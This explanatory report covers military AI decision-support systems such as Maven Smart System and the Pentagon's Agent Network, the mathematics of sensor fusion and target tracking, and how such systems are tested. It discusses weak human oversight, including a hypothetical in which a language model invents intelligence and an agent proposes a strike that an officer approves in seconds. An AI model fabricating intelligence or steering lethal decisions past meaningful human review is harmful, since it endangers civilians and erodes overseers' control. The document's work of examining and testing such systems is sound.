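# Sensor fusion and AI-generated courses of action in military decision support: how they work and how they are tested before use

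## What these systems do and what must be checked before use

A military decision-support system is software that informs a commander or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have long used simple versions, for instance to plot radar contacts or work out which aircraft has enough fuel to reach a place. Newer systems do much more, merging reports from satellites, drones, intercepted signals and written intelligence into one picture and proposing what to do about it. To produce these proposals, they increasingly use language models, which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can read documents and write plans. US forces used such a system in the 2026 war with Iran, and tens of thousands of people now have access to it.

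### From a sensor to a decision

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher along a road. A computer-vision model (an AI model that finds objects in images) marks one patch of the video as a probable launcher. That mark is a detection, a single report that a sensor, or a model processing its data, has found something.

A single detection is of little use on its own. The truck may pass behind a building, or a radar aircraft a hundred kilometers away may report a moving vehicle at almost the same spot, which could be the same truck or another one. Software compares each new detection with earlier ones and works out which probably belong to the same object. For each object it keeps a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, movement and identity. Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors or sources in this way into one estimate of what objects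 are present and where they are.

The track then appears on a shared map, next to friendly units, protected sites such as hospitals, and perhaps thousands of other tracks. The next step is to work out possible courses of action. Each is a possible plan for the mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with which resources. For the launcher, one course of action is to send a jet that is twenty minutes away. Another is to keep the drone overhead and wait to see where the truck goes. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, picks one, rejects them all or asks for more information.

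Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so an error in one step can carry through to the rest. If the vision model mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the fusion software may track the tanker very precisely, and the planning software will find the quickest way to destroy it. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI. Her central complaint in presenting the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* is that a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, feed into one another. ("Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.)

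### How a staff plans

The US Army plans operations through a sequence called the military decision-making process, and other armies have close equivalents. For example, when a brigade of a few thousand soldiers is ordered to cross a river, its staff begins with mission analysis, which states the problem, limits, assumptions and risks. The staff then develops several courses of action, perhaps one crossing at a bridge and one by boat further upstream, and tests each against the enemy's likely actions. It compares them on criteria such as speed and expected losses and recommends one. The commander decides, and the staff turns the decision into orders.

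Software can be used at any of these steps. A language model can extract the tasks and deadlines from a higher headquarters' order and draft options. A simulation can play the options through, and a scoring algorithm can rank them. How easily people catch the software's mistakes depends heavily on the step where it is used. If a model drops a restriction during mission analysis, such as a ban on artillery near a certain town, every option that follows may break it, and a commander who sees only a ranked list at the end is unlikely to notice. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) expresses similar doubt that people are meaningfully in control of targeting if they approve a final output without examining the data, assumptions and intermediate steps behind it.

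### Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It reports that the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, ranging from drone video and radar to signals intelligence and documents, and has added more since. According to Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, analysts before Maven spent 97 percent of their time gathering such data and 3 percent analyzing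 it.

A computer-vision model labels potential targets in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. A human analyst is responsible for checking the label. The user can then select the target and see which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options, and in the Pentagon's demonstrations users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. They can order the strike from the same interface and watch the result. The Pentagon says this work used to be spread across eight or nine separate systems.

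Language models were added to Maven later. CSIS lists three tools that run on them. Maven Threads answers questions about documents users upload, Maven Agent Studio offers interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets users build their own functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work, but the Pentagon ordered its removal over a dispute with the company. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war.

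How much the targeting relies on language models is hard to determine. "Contributed to workflows" could mean summarizing reports or proposing targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources familiar with US operations who said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders, a more direct role in targeting than summarizing reports. An anonymous official credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no public data support either number.

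The scale of use is much clearer. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before it. In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee in May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), says that Maven and a companion data platform have helped strike upwards of 13,000 targets and that Maven has over 50,000 users. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 users is less reliable because it is extrapolated from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Use has kept growing since the testimony. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of October 1 opened Maven to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves. Officials told Terrill that the system processes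 about 6 million pages of text a day.

Claims about speed need more care. Stanley writes that Maven and the data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that synchronizing targeting in the Middle East went from weeks to hours. These figures probably describe different jobs, since software can search a database or rank weapons in seconds, but several headquarters need longer to agree on a day's targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, gave CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* an outside estimate of about a thousand potential targets processed a day and possibly under four hours to turn around the next strike.

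All these numbers measure speed or volume. So does the most striking prewar result, which CSIS takes from an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Readers can't tell from this result how many of the detections were correct, or how often the 20 people rejected a recommendation. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gives no measurement of either. Stanley goes further and tells Congress that the question now "is not whether it works" but how to extend it to over three million users, which is premature given the public evidence.

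### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, which are language models with tools, memory and a goal that take many steps without instructions for each. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". With Maven, as CSIS describes it, a user picks a target and asks what could strike it, whereas here the software starts the process. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, and that the first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Suppliers include Palantir and a smaller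 company, Lumbra.

The announcement contains one sentence on testing, which promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It doesn't specify a measure of success, a required score or who will do the testing. It also promises the new capabilities on "aggressive timelines".

A Defense Department intelligence security official who does not work directly on the program told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The outlet's article *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that governing all of the agents will be nearly impossible. Stanley reports that by May the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform had deployed over 60,000 agents across the department, for office work and for tasks such as guidance on the law of armed conflict.

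### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That description puts it outside the department's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomy in weapons, defines such a weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. A decision-support system only makes recommendations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on this distinction when he told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

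Cooper's two statements are in tension. In the road example, a language model might summarize some intelligence reports overnight and invent a line saying that a warehouse by the road stores missiles. An AI agent reads the summary, finds the warehouse on the map, matches it with a jet twelve minutes away and sends the proposed strike to an officer, who has forty more to review. The officer approves it in fifteen seconds. A person formally made the decision, but software chose the target, the weapon and the time, and the officer never opened the original reports. An autonomous weapon working from the same summary would have hit the same warehouse. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a similar case, in which a partly hallucinated assessment leads to a recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

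If analysts vetted the warehouse over several weeks, fifteen seconds may be enough to confirm that nothing has changed. Judging a review therefore requires knowing about the earlier work as well as the time spent on final approval. For the Iran war, that earlier work is hard to judge from outside. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but neither CSIS nor Stanley says how many people reviewed them or for how long.

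Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, suggests that operators often treated its recommendations as though a human had made the decision, according to Just Security. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control because AI compresses the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

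CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the force. A revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. The revision also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. The label "decision support" is little help in judging a particular system. It matters more whether the people using it can tell a bad recommendation from a good one in the time they have.

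### Four questions for validation

Validation means showing that a system is good enough for a stated use. Validating these systems requires answering four questions.

Testing must establish whether the picture is accurate. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snow. Today's models are almost certainly better, but the snow result shows how an average can hide the conditions in which a system fails. The picture can also be wrong when every sensor works, because a database entry is years old. Press reports point to outdated intelligence as a cause of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

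A plan can fail even when the sensor picture is perfect, so the options must also be checked to see whether they are workable and lawful. A jet may be close enough to the target but lack the right weapon. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The criteria in Maven's public demonstrations are time to strike, distance and fuel, which don't cover any of these checks.

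Testing the model alone can't show whether people decide better with the tool than without it. Some users will show automation bias, relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and others will show algorithm aversion, rejecting advice they ought to use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current model evaluations reveal little about behavior in hierarchical, high-pressure settings like military operations, where over-reliance and the loss of human skill are known risks.

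The last question is whether the answers still hold after the system or the situation changes. Both change quickly. A model tested in summer may not be used in snow until December. The Pentagon ordered the removal of the language model inside Maven during a war, and test results for Claude don't automatically apply to Grok or any other replacement. The data also change. Stanley told Congress that Maven's teams had added new signals-intelligence sources and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Each new feed can alter the picture examined in earlier tests.

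## Combining reports from many sensors into one picture

A new feed improves the picture only if software can relate its data to the existing data. Fusion software first converts all reports to a common time reference and coordinate system. It then works out which reports concern the same object, updates that object's position and identity, and merges the result with tracks from other units. Most of the mathematics is decades old, and it works well when each source's stated error is accurate and no evidence is counted twice. If either condition fails, the map on the screen gives little sign of it.

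### The JDL levels

Engineers usually sort fusion tasks by the JDL model, drawn up in the 1980s by a working group of the US Defense Department's Joint Directors of Laboratories. In its revised form, Level 0 deals with signals, such as a radar echo. Level 1 estimates the position, movement and identity of single objects, which includes tracking them. Level 2 identifies relations between objects. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, by Steinberg, includes the analysis of an enemy's force structure in this level, for instance working out that a truck with a launcher belongs to the same battery as a radar vehicle nearby. Level 3 predicts what the situation may lead to, including what the enemy could do next, and Level 4 assesses how well the fusion system itself is working.

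The model's developers never meant its numbering as a fixed sequence. Several of them write in *Perspectives On Information Fusion* (2023), the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion, that knowledge of a situation can also help to identify an object. For example, a contact that sails in formation with warships is probably a warship. They also separate fusion, which estimates the state of the world, from deciding what to do about it. On that view, fusion includes predicting an enemy's course of action but not proposing one's own.

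Fusion labels need to be used carefully in a contract or test report because their meanings vary. Passmore's *Reclassifying Fusion* catalogs 1,647 fusion methods and counts at least ten naming schemes in current use. "Level 2" means assessing a situation to one engineer and combining image features to another. A buyer is better off asking whether the product outputs a track, a relation between tracks or a forecast.

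### Common time and coordinates

A radar measures distance and direction from its own antenna, while a camera on a drone gives a direction from a moving aircraft. Software has to convert both into the same coordinates, a step called registration, which requires the exact position and orientation of each sensor. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that an angular error of a thousandth of a radian, barely noticeable in an image, can shift an object by a meter at long range. At 50 kilometers, the shift is 50 meters. Heat, wear and even software updates can change a sensor's calibration, so it has to be rechecked after installation.

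Registration errors are worse than random noise because they don't average out. A misaligned radar puts the truck in the same wrong place every time. If nobody corrects the error, the software may form several tracks for one target, which *Radar Networks* (2020), a review of the field, calls ghosts. A commander would then see two launchers where there is one. The usual remedy is to estimate the misalignment along with the target's position, which works if the sensors detect enough of the same objects to compare.

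Timing causes similar trouble. Software should apply each measurement at the time the sensor took it, which may be well before the report arrives. If a report spends 20 seconds in a relay and the truck drives at 20 meters per second, using the arrival time puts the truck 400 meters behind its true position. A good tracker keeps a short history, inserts the late report where it belongs and recalculates everything after it. This requires synchronized clocks. *Self-Assessment and Correction of Sensor Synchronization* (2024) found that time offsets between sensors noticeably degraded the track even for a simulated vehicle driving straight ahead at constant speed.

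### Which reports belong together

Suppose a radar track puts the truck 5,000 meters along a road from a checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 100 meters. The standard deviation is the typical size of the error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than this. A drone then reports a vehicle at 5,200 meters, with a standard deviation of 200 meters. To judge whether it is the same truck, software compares the 200-meter gap with the combined error of both sensors. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224 meters, so a 200-meter gap is consistent with a single truck. A vehicle at 5,900 meters would be four standard deviations away and is almost certainly a different one. Engineers call the largest gap the software accepts a gate. In this example, a gate that accepts 99 percent of true matches would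 reject any vehicle reported more than 576 meters from the radar position.

Several candidates often pass the gate. The simplest way to choose among them is global nearest neighbor, which pairs all tracks with all detections so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible. For example, two tracks might be at 0 and 100 meters, with new detections at 90 and 210 meters. Matching the closest pair first would give the 90-meter detection to the second track and force the first to jump 210 meters, for a total of 10² + 210² = 44,200. The other pairing totals only 90² + 110² = 20,200, so the method chooses it and moves both tracks forward by about 100 meters, which is much more plausible for two trucks in a column.

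Global nearest neighbor matches each report to a track immediately and doesn't revise the match later. If the launcher truck and a water tanker pass each other at a crossroads, one wrong match can swap their tracks, leaving the tanker labeled "launcher" with nothing in its later track to show the error. Joint probabilistic data association avoids committing to a single match by moving each track toward a weighted average of the candidate reports, although early versions tended to merge tracks that were close together. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps both possibilities, swapped and not swapped, until later reports show which is more likely. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially, so the software has to keep discarding unlikely ones.

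Draves, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including two co-authors from Lockheed Martin, tested the last approach in *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses*. They simulated a constellation of 108 satellites, ten of which observed a cluster of aircraft. Each satellite measured only directions, so at least two had to see an aircraft to locate it. The new method quickly distinguished all the aircraft, while a tracker that used global nearest neighbor performed poorly at first and created duplicates. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the researchers compared its final answers, made with hindsight, with the other tracker's immediate ones. The new method also got its clean results partly by discarding data, which an operator looking at such a display would not see. Fewer than 80 percent of the satellites' tracks made it into the final picture,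 and one aircraft's estimated position drifted near the end because too few views of it were left.

Software also has to decide when a track begins and ends. A common rule confirms a new track only after, say, three detections in five attempts, and keeps it for a limited time when the object disappears behind a building. Stricter settings put fewer false tracks on the map but take longer to show a real launcher.

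### Updating position

Once the software has matched the drone's report to the truck, it combines the two positions. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between an update step and a predict step. The update weights each reading by its inverse variance, the variance being the square of the standard deviation. The radar's variance is 10,000 and the drone's is 40,000, so the radar gets four times the weight:

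(4 × 5,000 + 1 × 5,200) / 5 = 5,040 meters

The inverse variances add, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1 / (1/10,000 + 1/40,000) = 8,000 and a standard deviation of about 89 meters. It is more precise than the estimate from the better sensor alone.

In the predict step, the filter moves the estimate forward to the time of the next report. If the truck drives away from the checkpoint at 20 meters per second, it should be at 5,240 meters ten seconds later. Its speed is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 meters per second. Over ten seconds, this adds (5 × 10)² = 2,500 to the variance of the position and raises its standard deviation from 89 to about 102 meters. Real filters add more variance to account for braking and turning. The next report reduces the uncertainty again.

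The figure of 89 meters is less reliable than it looks, because the formula uses only the sensors' stated errors and ignores how far apart their readings are. If the drone had reported 5,500 meters, which is still inside the gate, the fused position would be 5,100 meters and the standard deviation would still be 89 meters. A gap that large, if it persists, points to a misaligned sensor or a second vehicle. Gammelli and colleagues therefore advise engineers to keep monitoring the differences between predicted and actual readings.

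A filter built for steady motion also lags when the target turns. One solution is to run several Kalman filters side by side, for example one for straight flight and one for each kind of turn, and to weight them by how well they fit the latest reports. European air traffic control began using such a tracker, ARTAS, in the 1990s, and according to ISIF it now operates in 43 Eurocontrol countries. That is good evidence that the mathematics works at scale, although airliners don't hide or send out decoys.

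### Updating identity

Software can't average "fishing boat" and "warship", so it combines reports of a contact's identity using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose one in five contacts in a stretch of sea is a warship. The prior probability, before any sensor reports, is then 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a sensor reports "warship" for 80 percent of warships and 10 percent of other ships, so that the report is eight times likelier if the contact is a warship. One such report multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67. A second, independent report multiplies them by eight again, to 16 to 1, or 0.94.

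Suppose the second report only repeats the first. For example, a ship might have received the drone's classification over a data link and passed it on under its own name. The repeat would have arrived whatever the contact was, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and the correct probability is still 0.67. Software that treats the two reports as independent gives 0.94, an error called double counting. The estimated chance that the contact is something else falls from one in three to one in seventeen without any new evidence.

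Many pairs of sources fall between these extremes. Two vision models trained on the same images will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that, after the first "warship" report, a second is only twice as likely if the ship is a warship as if it isn't. The odds then double to 4 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.8. Testers can measure that factor of two only by running both models on the same ships and counting how often they are wrong together, not by testing each model separately.

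The result also depends on the prior. In waters where one contact in fifty is a warship, two independent reports of a warship raise the probability to only 0.57.

### Merging tracks from different units

Double counting affects positions too. Units often exchange finished tracks instead of raw measurements because tracks need far less bandwidth, but the errors in those tracks may have common causes. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which concerns drones that track objects at sea, lists several: the drones may start from the same earlier estimate, observe the same things, use the same model of motion or relay one another's information.

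If the radar and the drone in the truck example both rely on the same slightly wrong reference point, their errors might have a correlation of 0.5. The usual weighting would still give 5,040 meters, with a stated standard deviation of 89 meters, lower than the radar's 100 meters on its own. The true standard deviation would be 106 meters, so adding the drone would make the estimate less accurate.

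A network can avoid this if it records what each unit contributed. Each unit can send only the information it has added since the last shared estimate, and the receiver combines these additions. In the simulation by Draves and colleagues, satellites attach an identification number to every sensor's track, so two fusion centers can find overlaps by comparing lists of numbers. Together, the two centers produced the same picture as a single central one, but the delay between them was only 10 milliseconds.

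Often nobody knows how the errors are related, particularly when allies or older systems supply the tracks. Covariance intersection is a cautious method for this situation. It combines two variances P₁ and P₂ as follows:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

Here ω is a weight between 0 and 1, which the software usually chooses to minimize the resulting variance P. Ordinary fusion gives both terms a full weight of one, as if the estimates shared no evidence. In covariance intersection the weights add up to one, so shared evidence can't count twice. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a simple example in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. The combined estimate also has a variance of 1, whereas assuming independence would reduce it to 0.5.

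For the truck, the best choice puts all the weight on the radar and none on the drone, so the estimate stays at 5,000 meters with a standard deviation of 100 meters. Covariance intersection is more useful when sensors have different strengths. If a radar is accurate to 10 meters in distance but only 100 meters sideways, and a drone viewing the truck from the side has the opposite strengths, the method gives a standard deviation of about 14 meters in both directions. Assuming the two reports are independent would give about 10 meters.

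*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) compared the methods on simulated tracks while increasing the share of common error. Fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, while covariance intersection did not. However, covariance intersection is less precise. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which its limit on the error is guaranteed but very conservative. ISIF mentions a newer variant, inverse covariance intersection, as a compromise. Even covariance intersection depends on each incoming track having a correct error estimate, and it can't help if the two tracks belong to different trucks.

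### Raw data, features or decisions

The kind of data units send one another also determines which mistakes the receiver can still correct. Fusing raw data preserves the most evidence. A faint patch of heat under a camouflage net and a weak radar echo from the same spot may each be too little for a detection, but software that examines them together may detect a vehicle. But sending raw data takes a lot of bandwidth, and fusing it requires nearly perfect registration.

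Features are intermediate results, such as numerical descriptions of shape or movement that a neural network extracts from each sensor's data. They need less bandwidth than raw video and keep some of the evidence that a finished detection loses. Fusing decisions means combining finished detections or tracks, such as "launcher, probability 0.7, at this position". This needs the least bandwidth and is the easiest to use between different systems, but the receiver doesn't get the underlying sensor data, so headquarters has no image to check whether the drone's model mistook a tanker for a launcher.

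Gammelli and colleagues recommend fusing features within each vehicle and sharing finished tracks between vehicles, along with each track's uncertainty and measurement time. For targeting, a track should also include its origin, so the receiver can spot repeats, and a link to the original video, so an analyst can check the label.

### What neural networks now do

Feature fusion depends largely on neural networks. A common design converts each sensor's data into a grid of the ground seen from above and feeds the combined grids into one network. Good registration is still necessary. Gammelli and colleagues warn that if the timing is off, the network learns to compensate for the misalignment instead of learning about the scene.

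Neural networks let a tracker match reports to tracks by appearance as well as distance. A network turns each image of a vehicle into a list of numbers, and vehicles that look alike get similar lists. This makes the tracker less likely to swap the identities of a launcher and a tanker. *FutrTrack* (2025), a tracker for road traffic, gives an idea of how much a second type of sensor helps. On a standard set of driving recordings, a tracker that used only laser scans swapped identities 399 times. FutrTrack, which used the same detector but added camera images, swapped them 340 times. Its overall tracking score was considerably higher for pedestrians but no higher for buses. The gain is useful but modest, and road traffic doesn't test the tracker against deliberate disguise, such as a launcher made to look like a tanker. *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object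 Tracking* (2026) goes further and aims to have a network solve the pairing problem itself.

To update positions, developers can keep the classical filter and improve parts of it. *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (2025) uses neural networks to model how objects move and what sensors measure. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026) builds the filter itself as a neural network. Hybrids of classical filters and networks are easier to test because the filter still produces a predicted position and a stated error, which a tester can compare with the next report. A network that goes straight from sensor data to an assessment of the situation may give testers no intermediate prediction to check.

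Networks also supply most of the evidence on identity, usually as a score such as 0.9 for "launcher". Even if the score was accurate during training, it depends on the mix of images used there, so 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that the truck is a launcher. If half the training images showed launchers, a score of 0.9 means that a launcher is nine times as likely as another truck to produce such an image. On a road where one truck in a hundred carries a launcher, the probability that this truck is one of them is then about 0.08 by Bayes' rule. Developers therefore have to adjust the scores to local conditions before fusing them, and testers have to check the calibration under those conditions.

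### Adding databases and documents

Some information, such as a building's official purpose or what an informant said last month, comes from databases and documents rather than sensors. Before Maven, according to CSIS, analysts consulted disconnected systems with incompatible data formats, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different locations. Maven shows its sources on one map, which is not the same as fusing them. CSIS describes an interface in which users move easily between types of data, but it doesn't explain how far the software combines them into a joint estimate with a stated error. If the software doesn't do this, the analyst has to combine them mentally.

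Database records are hard to combine mathematically with sensor reports. The drone's report came with a standard deviation of 200 meters, but a database entry that reads "barracks" usually has no error estimate. Software that uses the entry without adding an estimate in effect treats its error as zero, and so gives it more weight than any sensor report.

Entries also don't become less certain with age unless someone programs them to. The truck's uncertainty grew within ten seconds because the filter contains a model of how trucks move, but an entry about a building can look the same after ten years. If 5 percent of such buildings change use each year, an entry that was right ten years ago has a 60 percent chance of having stayed right. According to press reports, outdated intelligence may also have led to the strike on the school in Minab.

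Matching database records is harder than matching radar reports. Radar reports have coordinates and error ranges, so software can apply a gate, which is a limit on how far apart two reports can be and still be matched. Two records about the same place may share only a name, spelled differently in each database, or one may give a street address and the other a map reference. Software then has to compare spellings and other details, and a mistake can merge two buildings or split one in two. If the databases aren't connected, software can't compare the records at all. Even when they are connected, a missing entry proves little, because few organizations know how often their database omits a place such as a school. Engineers can measure the equivalent for radar, such as how often it misses a truck at a given range.

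Documents are also prone to double counting. Three intelligence reports may all rely on one informant, and a language model's summary of them adds a fourth text that seems to agree. Counting these as four sources creates even more false confidence than the repeated warship report did.

Analysts can estimate the error in a record if they know how it was made. Lawrence Stone, a search theorist, and Keith Barron, a geologist, describe a civilian example in ISIF's magazine. They were looking for Logroño, a Spanish gold-mining town in Ecuador that disappeared from the records in the 17th century. A 1574 map shows the town. Mapmakers then could measure latitude much better than longitude, which requires accurate portable clocks, so the map is more reliable from north to south than from east to west. Stone's company combined the old records with modern geological data into a probability map, and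 in 2022, after a six-year search, Barron's mining company announced that it had found the town in a high-probability area. A targeting staff can't spend six years on one building, so each database entry would need to include its date, source and method from the start.

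## Testing whether the combined picture is right

Outdated database entries and ghost tracks look the same on the map as current entries and real tracks. Testers need an independent record of what was really there, called ground truth, to tell them apart. They run the system, compare its picture with that record and count the differences.

### Establishing the true situation

On a test range, testers know what is present and where it is because they set it up. They drive trucks along planned routes with a satellite-navigation logger in each, and they hide a launcher under a net at a surveyed spot. The loggers have to be much more accurate than the system under test. A logger error of 3 meters is fine for checking a track with a stated error of 89 meters, but too large for checking a camera that should be accurate to 2 meters. The loggers' clocks must also agree with the system's.

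Recorded data are cheaper, and testers can replay the same recording through every new version of the software. But people have to label the objects first, and they make mistakes. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told The Wire China that the military volunteers who first labeled its video were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. If no labeler noticed the launcher under the net, the software's failure to detect it won't count as a miss, as it would on the range. And if developers trained the model on the test recordings, a high score may only reflect memorization.

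### Errors in position and time

Testers count misses (real objects without a track) and false tracks (tracks without a real object), and measure the position error of the remaining tracks. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, combined all three in one measure, GOSPA, which *UNILocPro* (2025) describes as widely used in tracking. With squared errors, the formula that *Non-Myopic Sensor Control for Target Search and Track* (2023) gives becomes:

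GOSPA = √(sum of squared position errors + (c²/2) × (misses + false tracks))

The tester pairs tracks with objects in whichever way gives the lowest total. The cut-off distance c sets the penalty for a miss or a false track. A miss and a false track together add c² to the total, so leaving a track and an object unpaired gives a lower total when they are more than c apart.

Suppose three trucks are on a road and c is 200 meters. System A tracks two of them with errors of 30 and 40 meters, misses the third and shows one false track. Its score is √(900 + 1,600 + 40,000), or about 206 meters. System B tracks all three, but each track is 120 meters off. Its score is √(3 × 14,400), or about 208 meters. The scores are nearly equal, but a commander who needs an accurate truck count would prefer B, and one who needs an exact position would prefer A. A test report should therefore give the components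 and the value of c along with the total.

GOSPA compares positions at one moment, so its score stays the same if the launcher and the tanker exchange labels at a crossroads. Testers have to count these identity swaps separately.

They also have to check whether the system states its errors correctly. If the stated standard deviation is correct and errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of actual errors are smaller than it, and the squared error divided by the stated variance averages 1. In the earlier example, where a radar and a drone relied on the same wrong reference point, the stated variance was 8,000 square meters and the true variance was 11,200. The ratio would average 1.4, and only about 60 percent of errors would be smaller than the stated standard deviation of 89 meters.

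Delay is the time between a sensor taking a reading and the operator seeing the result. An average can hide long delays. If most updates take two seconds but one in twenty takes a minute, a vehicle moving at 20 meters per second will sometimes appear 1,200 meters behind its actual position. Testers should measure the slowest updates as well as the average, with as many tracks on the map as the system would handle in war.

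### Errors in identity

For identity, testers tabulate what each object was against what the software called it. Engineers call this a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 1,000 trucks:

| Actual type | Labeled launcher | Labeled tanker | Labeled other truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher (50) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Tanker (150) | 12 | 130 | 8 |
| Other truck (800) | 8 | 12 | 780 |

The software gets 940 labels right, an accuracy of 94 percent, but it recognizes only 30 of the 50 launchers. Of the 50 trucks it labels as launchers, 20 are something else, mostly tankers.

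The categories have to suit the decision. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting can require telling a T-72 from a T-90, a later Russian model. Pierson formerly directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which builds Maven's vision models. For targeting, the table should have separate rows for ambulances and school buses, because a single row for "other truck" would hide the worst mistakes.

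To test calibration, testers collect all the labels to which the software assigned about 90 percent confidence and check whether about 90 percent of them are right, then repeat this at other confidence levels. An experimental US Air Force targeting model would have failed this test badly in 2021. According to Military Times, an Air Force general said the model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90 percent, and blamed the training data. Software can also be well calibrated without being useful. If one truck in a hundred on a road carries a launcher, software that gives every truck a 1 percent chance of carrying one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which truck has the launcher.

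### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are of the type sought. A detector finds 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900. It raises 95 true alarms and 198 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are right. Its overall accuracy is 98 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm.

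A test set often contains a much larger share of targets than real terrain does. With 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects, the same detector would raise 950 true alarms and 20 false ones, so 98 percent of its alarms would be correct. Testers should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that users can work out the share of correct alarms for their own area. In the area with 10,000 objects, finding every target would raise that share to only 34 percent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 percent would raise it to 83 percent.

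Testers can count false alarms per square kilometer of satellite imagery, because any rock or shadow can set off an alarm and the images therefore contain no fixed number of "other objects". *Point, click, destroy* (2026), an unsigned review of Manson's book, puts Maven's rate at ten per square kilometer long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 false detections for analysts to reject.

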